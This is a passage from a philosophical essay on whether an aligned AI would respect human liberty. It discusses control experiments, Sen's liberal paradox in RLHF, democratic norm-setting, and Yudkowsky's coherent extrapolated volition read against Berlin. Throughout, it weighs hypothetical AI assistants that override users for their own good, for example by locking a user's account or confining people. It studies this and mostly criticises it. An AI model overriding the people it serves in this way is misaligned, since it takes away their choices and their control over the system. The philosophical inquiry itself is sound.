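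An earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), had 108 participants, and each bet paid $20. Most of the choices that went against participants' own estimates came when the two chances of winning were within ten percentage points of each other. When the chances differed by more than twenty points, participants almost always took the better bet. Of the 69 people who followed a consistent rule, 45 never clearly gave up money either way, 18 gave it up to keep control and six gave it up to avoid control. So people in this experiment behaved rather like the weighing AI. Many liked to rely on themselves, but they gave up control when the alternative was clearly better.

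In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) used an experiment in Zurich to separate the value of control from the value of its results more carefully. One player, the principal, started in control of a project and could hand control to another, the agent. Whoever had control chose one of two versions of the project and decided how much costly effort to put in. More effort made success more likely. The principal had to state the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over control. At that minimum, she should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

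These choices produced two gambles for each principal, one from keeping control and one from handing it over. Later in the session, the principals put a price on each gamble without knowing where it came from. If control had no value in itself, the two prices should have matched. The principals priced the gamble from handing over control 16.7% higher on average, so they had wanted a better gamble before giving up control. This was true of 83% of the 69 principals. Only 9% would pay anything to roll the dice themselves, so the principals don't seem to have thought that being in charge brought them luck.

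In Ruth's example, c is 10 and the large bet is worth 60 to her. That makes c 16.7% of the bet's value, which happens to match the average from Zurich. For a weighing AI to let her make that bet, c would have to be 40, four times as much.

Bartling and colleagues also found that the value of control roughly doubled when they doubled all the payoffs. This helps the defenders a little, because it suggests that people care more about choosing when more depends on the choice. But if V(h), V(a) and c all double, the AI's decision stays the same. Ruth loses control when V(a) rises far enough above V(h), and the experiment gives no reason to expect c to grow as fast as that gap.

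Bartling and colleagues found that principals valued control more when their interests were closer to the agent's. This is surprising because one might expect people to stop caring who decides once the other party wants much the same thing. The argument from definition gains some of its appeal from that expectation. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making decisions that also benefit someone else. That explanation may not apply when the agent is an AI, which might have no interests of its own to benefit.

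In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI that was better at the game than they were. Across three games, the AI served as an Advisor that recommended moves, a Coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and a Delegate that played for them. Players could always ignore it and act for themselves. The Advisor was the favourite of 44% of participants, and the Delegate of only 19%. Yet groups made significantly larger total gains only when they could use the Delegate. With the Advisor and the Coach, players often changed or ignored good suggestions. An AI would therefore advise these players if it followed their stated preferences, but play for them if it tried to increase their winnings.

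People don't seem to object to AI in particular. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) found that participants delegated too little to both human and AI agents, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. The researchers suspect that people generally want to decide for themselves. Still, participants were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Lenders in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) were also more willing to delegate decisions to an algorithm than to a person. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of AI agents at work and at home, participants often wanted AI to do much of a task while people kept oversight or the final decision.

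An experiment from TWI, a Swiss economics institute, is harder to fit with the argument from definition. In *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, people could let an algorithm choose lotteries for them. Most were willing to use one that maximised expected winnings, but clearly fewer would use one designed to choose as they would, based on their past choices. The second algorithm was closer to an aligned AI because it was meant to follow each person's preferences. People may be more willing to delegate a calculation than a judgement about their own tastes.

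In all these experiments, the participants decided for themselves whether to hand over control, so the results measure the payment people will accept to give up a decision, not how much they mind when someone takes it from them. A man who pays a gardener £50 to prune his roses may be furious if a stranger prunes them for free without asking. An AI that set c at 16.7% and then overrode Ruth would be confusing the two, because she never agreed to give up the decision.

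Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask people in many countries about the conflict more directly. Respondents say which they would consider more important if they had to choose between freedom and equality, and then between freedom and security. Their answers show which of two words they rank higher, but not how much security they would want in return for a particular freedom. Berlin would have doubted that anyone could say how much without knowing the situation.

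### Do people hold some liberties as rights?

Defenders can reply that c misdescribes what Ruth values. She may think the account is hers and no benefit to her entitles anyone else to lock it, rather than that her freedom is worth 10 or 40. If so, a perfectly aligned AI would know this and treat her liberty as a side constraint. This argument is much stronger than the original because freedom doesn't have to outweigh everything else. People's values only have to include rights, and it seems clear that they often do. For example, most people think a competent adult may refuse an operation even if she will die without it, and they don't first ask how much her refusal is worth to her.

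But people treat the same liberty differently in different cases. Someone who insists on her right to refuse the operation may also support a seat belt law, although both concern risks to her own body. Ruth may say that nobody can tell her what to do with her money, yet vote for compulsory pension contributions. She may also support legal limits on other gamblers' stakes but resent any limit on her own.

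Her assistant could interpret this in several ways. Perhaps Ruth believes in a right with exceptions, and pensions are one of them. Perhaps she gives freedom great weight, but pensions are important enough to outweigh it. Or perhaps she has made a mistake and would give up one of her views if she thought about it. All these interpretations fit what she has said and done, but they have different implications for tonight's bet. Her present attitudes don't determine which interpretation is right, so even an assistant that knew them perfectly couldn't tell. Its designers would have to give it a rule for interpreting them.

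The rule they choose could easily turn her rights into weights. A system that learns what people want often represents it as a single score to maximise. Whenever Ruth accepts less freedom in return for something else, a finite weight on freedom can account for her choice. Even if she has never accepted such a trade, a very heavy weight would fit her choices as well as a right would. The weight and the right would give different results only if someone offered her a benefit larger than any she has yet refused, and a very capable AI could find one.

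Many philosophers think rights hold until respecting them would have extremely bad consequences. For an AI, it matters a great deal how designers measure those consequences. Suppose they let the assistant override Ruth only if its choice would be better than hers by more than 50. This amounts to setting c at 50, and an AI whose choices were worth 150 would override all ten of her decisions in the table. Suppose instead that they let it intervene only if her own choice would ruin her life, which they define as being worth less than 20. None of her ten choices is that bad, so the assistant would leave all of them alone, however good its own choices became.

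A floor of this kind fits Berlin's view that avoiding extreme suffering comes first. It also seems closer to what most people want from a friend, who might take away your car keys when you are drunk but not when you are driving to a bad restaurant. But Ruth can value freedom without wanting such a floor. She may have no settled opinion about where it should be, or whether losing her savings would fall below it. Designers who want a floor would have to argue for one and build it into the target.

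### Hard choices

So far the arithmetic has relied on the assumption that Ruth's choice is always better than the AI's, worse than it, or equally good. Chang (2025) rejects this assumption in a draft paper, *Aligning AI with Human Values*. Suppose that Ruth could carry on as an accountant or become a lumberjack, careers that Chang also uses as examples. The two lives are very different, and each is better in some ways, but neither seems better overall. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary for accountants would make accounting the better choice, but often it wouldn't. Chang concludes that such options can be "on a par", which means that neither is better and they aren't equal, but people can still compare them and choose between them rationally.

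A sceptic may say that Ruth doesn't know enough about the two lives. Chang answers with a choice between two teas. You know how each tastes to you right now, but you may still judge that neither tastes better and that a small improvement in one wouldn't decide it. Others think hard choices come from vague language, as when it's unclear whether a picture shows a bus. People can settle that question by stipulating what "bus" means. But a court shouldn't choose a child's foster home by arbitrarily picking a definition of the child's best interests.

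Parity affects when an AI may override someone. An assistant that gives every option a single number might score accountancy at 70 and forestry at 81. With c at 10, it would overrule Ruth's decision to stay an accountant by a margin of one point. If the two careers are on a par, that margin doesn't reflect anything in her values, and the assistant has no grounds for saying that forestry is better. An AI that recognised parity would therefore override her less often than one that followed the formula.

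Chang goes further and argues that people can create value by committing themselves. If Ruth commits to a life in the forest, that life may become the best one for her, although it wasn't before. It remains on a par with accountancy if she drifts into it without committing. On this view, the assistant can't commit on her behalf. Even if it predicted perfectly which life she would commit to, the extra value would exist only once she had done so.

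Chang proposes an AI that labels such cases as hard choices and passes them to people. In the main example, a machine rates two job candidates, Arun and Bing, as on a par. Arun is more productive, while Bing is more creative and works better in a team. The hiring committee commits to productivity, and the machine then gives it slightly more weight when ranking later candidates. If the committee only pretended to commit, the machine would rank those candidates wrongly by the committee's real values.

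Chang comes close to the argument from definition when she suggests that an aligned AI might not become our overlord, since human flourishing is a human value. Her account of hard choices offers a better argument, because it explains why an AI couldn't match people's values without letting them choose. This argument doesn't weaken as AI improves if Chang is right that some choices would remain hard even for someone who knew everything. If those choices are hard only because people lack information, a better-informed AI could resolve them, and Chang would have to rely on c again.

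The argument covers only hard choices, though. By her own values, Ruth's large bet is worth 60 and keeping her savings is worth 100, so this isn't a hard choice and parity doesn't protect her. The AI also decides which choices are hard, so people won't hear about a hard choice that it mistakes for an easy one. And the person who chooses may not be the person whose life is at stake. The committee chooses between Arun and Bing, who have no say in it. Chang also counts some prison sentences as hard choices. The proposal would keep those decisions with human judges, but that wouldn't make the prisoners any freer.

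## Can an AI satisfy people's preferences and protect everyone's private choices?

An AI that serves Ruth's whole town has to consider her neighbours' preferences as well as hers. Some of them want her to stop gambling, although her bets cost them nothing. If the argument from definition is right, a perfectly aligned AI should give the townspeople whatever they all want and still leave each of them in charge of their own private affairs. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule for turning people's preferences into decisions can always do both.

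### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered rules for deciding which options are better for society as a whole, based on each person's ranking of them. He wanted such a rule to meet three conditions.

1. It works whatever preferences people have (unrestricted domain).
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher (the Pareto principle, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto).
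3. At least two people each have a private matter on which their own preference is decisive, whatever anyone else wants (minimal liberalism).

Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always find a best option. One of his examples of a private matter is the colour of your walls. If you prefer pink to white and everything else stays the same, you should have pink, even if most people would like your walls white. The third condition is very weak, because a country where only two people could choose their wall colour would meet it and yet hardly count as free. Even that little liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle.

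Sen illustrated the conflict with *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. His example has one copy of the book and two people, Prude and Lewd. Suppose an AI runs the library and can lend the copy to either of them or to nobody.

| Option | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| a: Prude reads the book | Second | First |
| b: Lewd reads the book | Third | Second |
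| c: Nobody reads the book | First | Third |

Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort. Lewd's second choice is to read it himself. The AI can compare the options in pairs.

1. Options a and c differ only in whether Prude reads the book. That is Prude's business, so c beats a.
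2. Options b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads it. That is Lewd's business, so b beats c.
3. Both of them prefer a to b, so a beats b.

The result is a cycle in which c beats a, a beats b, and b beats c. If the AI gives the book to Prude, it makes him read something he would rather not read. If it gives the book to Lewd, both of them would have preferred that Prude read it. If it locks the book away, it stops Lewd from reading what he likes. The AI can know both rankings perfectly and still have no option that meets Sen's conditions.

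*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two choices aren't fully independent in this example, since at most one person can read the single copy. But a second copy wouldn't remove the conflict. If each chose for themselves, Lewd would read the book and Prude wouldn't, but both would still prefer that Prude read it and Lewd didn't.

### Preferences about other people's lives

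The conflict arises because Prude and Lewd each care what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, Prude would be equally happy with b and c, and Lewd would like b best. They would no longer both prefer a to b, so the AI could lend the book to Lewd without going against a preference they share or interfering in anyone's private choice.

Such preferences can make private choices conflict even without the Pareto principle. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed this with an example of two people who each choose a colour for their own walls. One wants their walls to match, and the other wants them to differ. Whatever the colours, one person would rather repaint, so no combination respects both people's preferences about their own walls.

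Changing the conception of liberty doesn't help either. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that republican freedom is formally very similar to the freedom in Sen's condition, and that a version of the paradox applies to it as well. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can arise even when we allow for people understanding the same events differently, an approach some theorists had hoped would avoid it.

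In a large population, preferences about other people's lives can threaten liberty in a simpler way. Suppose that a small bet is worth 10 units of satisfaction to Ruth, and that 10,000 strangers each lose 0.01 units because they disapprove. Their losses add up to 100, so an AI that maximises total satisfaction will stop her from betting, although no stranger cares very much.

People often want to restrict strangers' choices, and they may mean well. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels asked participants to decide which payments other people could choose from. Each option paid some money that day and some half a year later, and options that paid more early paid less in total. When the menu included nothing early and 15 later, 15% of the participants withheld the option of 2 early and 9 later, and 31% withheld 4 early and 2 later.

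They could have advised the other person instead, by writing a message or marking an option with a red asterisk to advise against it, but many removed options anyway. They generally believed that they were helping. The people choosing ranked all three options without knowing which were available and then received the highest-ranked available one, so removing an option didn't save them the effort of resisting temptation.

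Ambuehl and colleagues found that the restrictions followed the Architects' own ideals, with patient Architects requiring more patience from others. Architects required slightly more patience when all the payments lay in the future, so they weren't just guarding people against the lure of immediate cash. They paid some attention to what the other person wanted, and were more lenient with people who were content to be impatient than with people who were unhappy about it. But they wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they would. The sums were small, but the Architects' choices predicted their political views. Lighter drinkers were also more supportive of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

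An AI that corrected the Architects' false beliefs about other people might persuade some Architects to leave the options in place. It couldn't correct their ideals that way, because valuing patience isn't a factual mistake. If it acted on those ideals, impatient people would have to live by patient people's standards, which is roughly what Ruth's neighbours want for her.

### Training AI on many people's preferences

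Developers already have to combine people's preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies two impossibility theorems to this process, Sen's and an earlier one by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

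Arrow's theorem is about voting with three or more options. Suppose a voting rule works for any preferences, respects unanimous ones, produces a consistent ranking, and compares any two options without regard to what people think of a third. Arrow proved that such a rule must make one voter a dictator. Mishra describes raters who divide as follows over three outputs, here labelled X, Y and Z.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
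|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | X | Y | Z |
| 45% | Y | Z | X |
| 25% | Z | X | Y |

Y wins if the rule is to pick the output with the most first choices. If the least popular output is dropped instead and its supporters' votes go to their second choice, X beats Y by 55% to 45%. In head-to-head votes, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is another cycle. Mishra infers that two companies could hire raters with the same preferences and still produce differently aligned models. For that reason, Mishra wants developers to publish their voting rules.

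Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem doesn't work. Two raters rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that its agenda is too complicated for either label. From best to worst, Rater A ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and Rater B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra finds an inconsistency, but these rankings don't contain a cycle. Both raters prefer "complicated" to "fascist". If B's preference decides between "not fascist" and "complicated", then "not fascist" comes first, and neither of the other statements is preferred to it by both raters. The theorem still holds, since other rankings do produce a cycle.

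Mishra also concludes that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but Sen's theorem shows only that every rule will fail for some possible set of preferences, which may not be the set people actually have. The theorem also concerns a single outcome for everybody. One of Mishra's examples is a student who doesn't want a classroom chatbot to use language she considers racist. The chatbot could avoid such language with her without changing how it talks to anyone else. Mishra similarly recommends aligning models with particular groups of users. But such tailoring satisfies everyone only if people don't mind what other people's chatbots do, and Prude would mind what Lewd's chatbot was writing.

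Sen's and Arrow's theorems also don't describe RLHF closely. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that RLHF doesn't directly address how to combine conflicting preferences. Classical results are hard to apply because developers choose among vast numbers of possible settings for a model, not from a short list. Research cited there also found that RLHF can give minority groups too little weight, a more ordinary threat to them than Sen's paradox.

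Researchers could collect more detailed preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes how theorists since Arrow have studied approvals, grades and strengths of preference as well as rankings. Some methods that use this information avoid Arrow's result, but they don't avoid Sen's, because the cycle in the library depends only on which option each person prefers, not on how strongly they prefer it.

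### Ways out of the paradox

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. On this view, the AI may lend the book to Lewd even though both men prefer that Prude have it. Other writers have tried to keep more of the principle, or to show that it does not conflict with liberty.

Robert Nozick, who treated rights as side constraints, thought Sen had misplaced them. In his view, people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and society then chooses among the possibilities that remain. Prude declines the book and Lewd borrows it, so the AI has nothing left to choose. Both would still prefer a to b, but that preference doesn't entitle anyone to take the book away from Lewd.

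This protects Lewd by assuming that what he reads is his own business. An AI that had only the two rankings, and didn't know what the letters stood for, could work out that both people prefer a to b, but not that Prude should decide between a and c. Even an AI that knew what the letters stood for would need a view about which matters are private. Prude, for example, may think the contents of the town library are everyone's business.

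Gibbard proposed that people can waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, and Prude likes that outcome least, so he does better to give up his right. Then a beats b, b beats c, and nothing beats a, so Prude reads the book, an outcome both prefer to b.

This is attractive if Prude and Lewd make the deal themselves. If the AI only infers that Prude would benefit from waiving his right, it may make him read the book without asking him. Even a real agreement might need enforcing, because once Lewd has given up his chance to read the book, Prude would prefer to leave it unread. Somebody also has to decide which rights people may trade away. Most people think you can sell your car but not yourself, and the two men's rankings of the three options don't settle whether the right to choose what you read can be traded.

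Another approach is to count only people's preferences about their own lives. This removes the cycle, but the AI then needs a way to tell those preferences from the rest. Ruth's sister may object to the bet partly because she disapproves of gambling and partly because Ruth will end up in her spare room. The AI would have to count only the second reason.

Ignoring every preference about other people would also be odd. Someone who wants strangers to be free to read what they like has a preference about strangers' lives. Defenders of the argument from definition rely on such preferences when they say that people value freedom for everyone. If the AI counts this preference but ignores Prude's, it has already decided in favour of liberty.

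The economists Hillinger and Lapham restricted the liberty instead. They held that liberals make no general presumption in favour of a person's free choice when it affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, called this an "empty box", because it would defend a person's freedom "only so long as nobody else objects". It would not protect minorities or privacy. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) models a similar restriction mathematically. Its liberalism covers only choices that leave everyone else exactly as satisfied as before, and can hold together with a form of the Pareto principle. But Lewd's reading upsets Prude, so this kind of liberalism doesn't protect it.

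Perhaps people would put the restriction on themselves. A liberal Prude could dislike what Lewd reads but not want his dislike to affect what Lewd may do. A perfectly aligned AI would then set his dislike aside because he wants it to. Only one of the two has to be liberal, because if either Prude or Lewd withdraws his preference for a over b, the preference is no longer unanimous and the AI can lend the book to Lewd.

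This is the best reply for the argument from definition, because people's own values supply the principle that protects liberty. But it works only when they hold that principle. If neither man does, the AI can protect Lewd's choice only by going against a preference that both of them hold and want it to act on. In a large town, far more than one person would have to hold back before an AI that adds up preferences would protect a private choice. If half of the 10,000 strangers withdrew their objections, Ruth would still lose, because the remaining objections would add up to 50 against her 10.

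Designers can therefore add a principle that doesn't come from people's preferences. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends this kind of step. If the method of combining preferences also uses external factors, the impossibility theorems no longer apply in their original form. A rule that reading is private could be one of those factors.

### Who may choose the principle?

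Someone has to choose the principle, and people who disagree with it will have to live with the result. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that AI should be aligned with principles that come out of fair processes. They criticise two familiar alignment targets, human intentions and the formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think neither gives enough guidance when an AI deals with several parties, or takes the need for justification seriously enough. The library example illustrates the problem with guidance, since it is hard to say whether lending the book to Lewd or keeping it from him would be more helpful.

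Gabriel and Keeling treat alignment as dealing fairly with people's claims. That suggests asking whether Prude has a claim over what Lewd reads or only a wish about it. A fair process might settle this, but a majority vote might not be fair, because a town where most people share Prude's views could ban the book. Gabriel has separately argued that AI systems which help run a society's main institutions must be publicly justifiable and support citizens' rights.

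In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine whether moral experts or the people an AI affects should choose its norms. Because reasonable people disagree about morality, developers can't justify an AI's restrictions by showing that its norms are correct. Supporters of democracy hope instead to justify the restrictions by giving everyone a say.

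Steingrüber and Baum then ask when an AI's norms coerce its users. In their example, an assistant refuses to buy meat because its norms forbid it. If the user can easily buy meat herself or switch to another assistant, she isn't coerced, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food wouldn't coerce her. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, its refusal may well coerce her. The people who chose its norms would then be coercing her through the AI. Steingrüber and Baum compare this with an abusive partner who controls someone's bank account.

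Supporters of democracy can't conclude from coercion alone that the norms should be democratic. They also have to show that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts couldn't deal with it another way. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with each of these claims. For instance, experts might weigh rival moral theories by how likely each is to be true and choose the norms that do best overall.

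A democratic procedure needs justification too. A free and equal vote depends on the principle that everyone should have an equal say, and some of the people affected may reject it. If the voters choose only norms that everybody accepts, there may be too few to regulate an AI. Prude and Lewd might agree that the AI shouldn't burn down the library but disagree about who may use it. If a majority adds more norms, the minority may again have to live under rules it never accepted.

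Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, and preventing any single AI, or group of similarly aligned AIs, from becoming unavoidable. The second proposal would help Ruth a great deal, because if her bank's assistant blocked her bets, she could move her account to a bank whose assistant doesn't. But her neighbours may want the other bank closed for the same reason that Prude wants the book locked away. The town would then have to decide whether their objection counts before Ruth could rely on having another bank to use.

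## Should the AI follow what people want now or what they would want on reflection?

Ruth's neighbours object to her bets, but some of them might stop objecting if they thought about it for a month. An AI that serves the whole town could act on what they want today or on what it predicts they would want after that month. It faces the same choice when it serves one person whose wishes would change with more thought, and either option can take away people's liberty.

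Suppose a dangerous epidemic breaks out, and nearly everyone in a country asks an AI to decide who may leave home. They also ask it to make the arrangement permanent, so no later government can weaken it. An AI that follows present preferences does as they ask, and they give up a freedom they will probably want back. An AI that follows idealized preferences may predict their regret and refuse to make the arrangement permanent. People then keep more of their negative liberty, but the AI has overruled the country about how to govern itself.

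Defenders of the argument from definition therefore have to say which preferences they mean. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a detailed attempt to follow what people would want on reflection while leaving humanity in charge.

### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks you for it, but you know that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is to take box A, while his *volition* is for box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known. Giving him the empty box he asked for wouldn't really help him.

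Yudkowsky lists several alternatives. You could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, or give him B. You could also burn box A, secretly move the diamond into A, or let Fred choose wrongly so that he learns to be more careful. Most of these would probably get Fred his diamond, but they affect his freedom differently. If you open the boxes, he chooses for himself. If you burn box A, you remove an option, which reduces his negative liberty even though he never wanted an empty box. If you move the diamond, he gets what he asked for without learning that you arranged it. An AI could therefore know exactly what Fred would want and still have to decide how much of the choice to leave to him.

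The example is easy because a Fred who knows where the diamond is differs very little from the real one. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what he would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He might give up many of his beliefs along the way, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he became.

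Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how far an AI can trust such a prediction.

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's wishes are. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is how much they contradict each other. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first. At a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

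### From one person's wishes to everyone's

CEV applies this to the whole of humanity. The AI predicts what people would want if they had changed in four ways.

1. They *knew more*. This corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's guess about the boxes.
2. They *thought faster*. Someone may plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a simpler method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
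3. They were *more the people they wished they were*. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but really he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI leaves the killing out of his volition.
4. They *had grown up farther together*. The AI predicts what people would want after living and arguing with each other, not what each would decide alone in a padded cell.

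The third change resembles the account of positive liberty based on desires about desires. The AI judges Fred's hatred by a standard Fred already accepts, so it isn't replacing his values with its own.

The AI then looks for agreement among these predicted wishes. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Arbital gives the example of an AI that finds that nearly everyone would want to be protected from a paperclip-making machine that would kill them, but that people would still disagree about pizza toppings. That AI should stop the machine but not interfere with the toppings. If the future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep their options open and wait. If their wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should stop safely instead of guessing.

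This protects some liberty even if nobody values liberty, because the AI has no mandate to settle questions on which people would still disagree. But it doesn't protect someone whom nearly everyone else would agree to restrict.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubts that people's wishes on reflection would agree at all. An AI can predict only a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and there may be no single collective volition that fits all of them. Hibbard also objects to the idea of a "final" state of humanity, since history suggests that people can always make further progress. He would prefer a superintelligence that keeps interacting with people to one that works out their volition in advance.

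The objection that CEV aims at a final state is partly unfair. Yudkowsky describes CEV as a starting point for working out what should replace it, and he allows for futures that nobody can yet predict. But ongoing interaction still matters for liberty, because an AI that keeps asking people what they want gives them the chance to decide, even if it could have predicted their answers. Hibbard's own alternative would protect their liberty less well, because it aims at long-term human happiness and so respects freedom only as far as freedom makes people happy.

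### Why a predicted "no" counts for more

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be conservative about a predicted "yes" and to listen carefully for a predicted "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. Under this rule, the AI needs much more agreement to steer humanity into a particular future than to keep humanity out of one.

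The rule works well in the epidemic. The AI predicts that people will regret a permanent lockdown, which is reason enough for it to refuse to impose one. It could still enforce a temporary lockdown.

But a "no" can restrict people too. The AI will stop a man who wants to smash a cheesecake, for reasons no living person can follow. The rule protects humanity's future options, which is different from leaving individuals alone. The rule is also hard to apply when there are only two options. If a patient will regret refusing an operation, the AI could treat its prediction as a "no" to the refusal or as a "yes" to the operation. It would intervene more readily under the first description.

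Yudkowsky became less attached to the rule while writing the essay. He came to see it as a feature of a pleasant world that people might choose later, and was no longer sure it belonged in the AI's starting instructions.

### Keeping humanity in charge

Yudkowsky warns of an "obvious moral hazard" in acting on other people's volitions. He writes that someone helping a friend shouldn't predict the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. His reasons are that people predict each other unreliably and are too inclined to interfere in each other's lives "for their own good".

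Yudkowsky applies different precautions to AI. Suppose a genie tries to explain to Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred tells it to stop talking back and follow orders. If the wish would kill Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting him. His reasons for holding back from interfering concern human failings, which an AI that predicted perfectly and had no urge to meddle wouldn't have.

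Even so, Yudkowsky wanted to keep humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny". Under CEV, people's present decisions count for something, but the AI may set a decision aside if they would later be horrified by it. In his words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". As people grow wiser, their decisions should come to match their volitions, and their direct vote could then take over. He considers it an advantage that humanity never hands its destiny to an external god.

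However, people's votes take over only once they largely match the volitions the AI was already following. Until then, people who disagree with the AI may be unable to outvote it. They may also be unable to argue with it, because Yudkowsky guessed that an AI running CEV would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning. He wanted people to invent their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for answers. But his rule for friends gives Fred the last word after he has heard the argument, and this AI might never tell Fred the argument.

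Yudkowsky also refused to write a bill of rights into the AI's starting instructions. He wrote that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he guessed that humanity's volition would add a bill of rights itself. One questioner worried that the majority's extrapolated wishes could coerce a minority, including people who only wanted power over their own lives. Yudkowsky admitted that this could happen, but replied that guaranteeing each individual such power would also mean making a choice on humanity's behalf, one that humanity could not later undo. A collective process could still decide to give individuals that power.

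His position is therefore more modest than the argument from definition. He cites the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain but care nothing for liberty, as a future to avoid, and he says that CEV takes people's wish for freedom into account. He expects CEV to lead to a good deal of freedom but doesn't promise it. Arbital describes a case in which 90% of people, even on reflection, would accept a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. One remedy it suggests is to approve or reject the outcome according to the idealized wishes of everyone who contributed to the project. This would prevent the slavery only if those wishes were against it.

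### Berlin on the "real" self

Berlin attacked the idea of a "real" self almost half a century before CEV, and his argument bears on any AI that follows idealized preferences. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. Even Mill would forcibly stop a man from crossing a bridge about to collapse if there was no time to warn him, but the man still hasn't chosen to be stopped.

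Berlin's example is the German philosopher Fichte, who thought that education must work so that pupils will later recognise the reasons for it. Fichte extended this to the state, which could compel ignorant people to become rational. On this view, anyone who resisted merely showed that he wasn't rational yet, so no complaint could count against the ruler.

CEV also depends on what people would choose if they were different. Yudkowsky mostly keeps this separate from what they choose now by calling one a volition and the other a decision. He also says that CEV has no moral authority and that nobody has to change their opinions to agree with it. But he remarks that in easy cases we skip a step and simply say that Fred wants box B. This does no harm when Fred would agree at once. When his volition is further from what he wants now, saying that he wants it does what Berlin warned about, which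 is to treat what someone would choose if they were different as what they actually want.

Much of Berlin's warning depends on rulers being mistaken or dishonest. Fichte couldn't know what his countrymen would want after their education, and a dictator can invent a "real" will for his people that matches his own. A perfectly aligned AI would know what people would want and wouldn't lie about it. Berlin also blames the belief that all rational people's ends must fit into one harmonious pattern. CEV doesn't depend on that belief, because the AI checks whether people's wishes agree and leaves people alone where their wishes conflict.

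Even if an AI knows perfectly what you would choose, you haven't chosen it. If it keeps you at home and correctly predicts that a wiser you would approve, you are still confined. Berlin said in a 1962 television interview that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom". Defenders of the confinement can say at most that the loss of freedom is worth it, as with the lock on Ruth's account.

Berlin also thought paternalism was an insult, even when it was kind. He said people want others to recognise them as entitled to live by their own purposes, which needn't be rational or benevolent. An AI could insult someone in this way even if it made no mistakes about him. Berlin didn't think this desire for recognition was strictly a desire for liberty, though he thought the two were close. The insult is therefore a second objection to benevolent coercion, but it doesn't by itself show that a person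 is unfree.

### The ideal adviser

Philosophers used idealized preferences to explain what is good for a person well before Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow them. The idea is appealing because better-informed wishes seem to be better ones. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) describes being thirsty and wanting to drink from a glass, until he learns that it contains poison.

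In the philosopher Peter Railton's account, something is good for you if a fully informed version of you, thinking about your situation, would want you to want it. Philosophers call this imagined person an ideal adviser. The adviser may want things for you that it wouldn't want for itself. For example, it would have no use for a guidebook to a strange city, but would still want you to want one.

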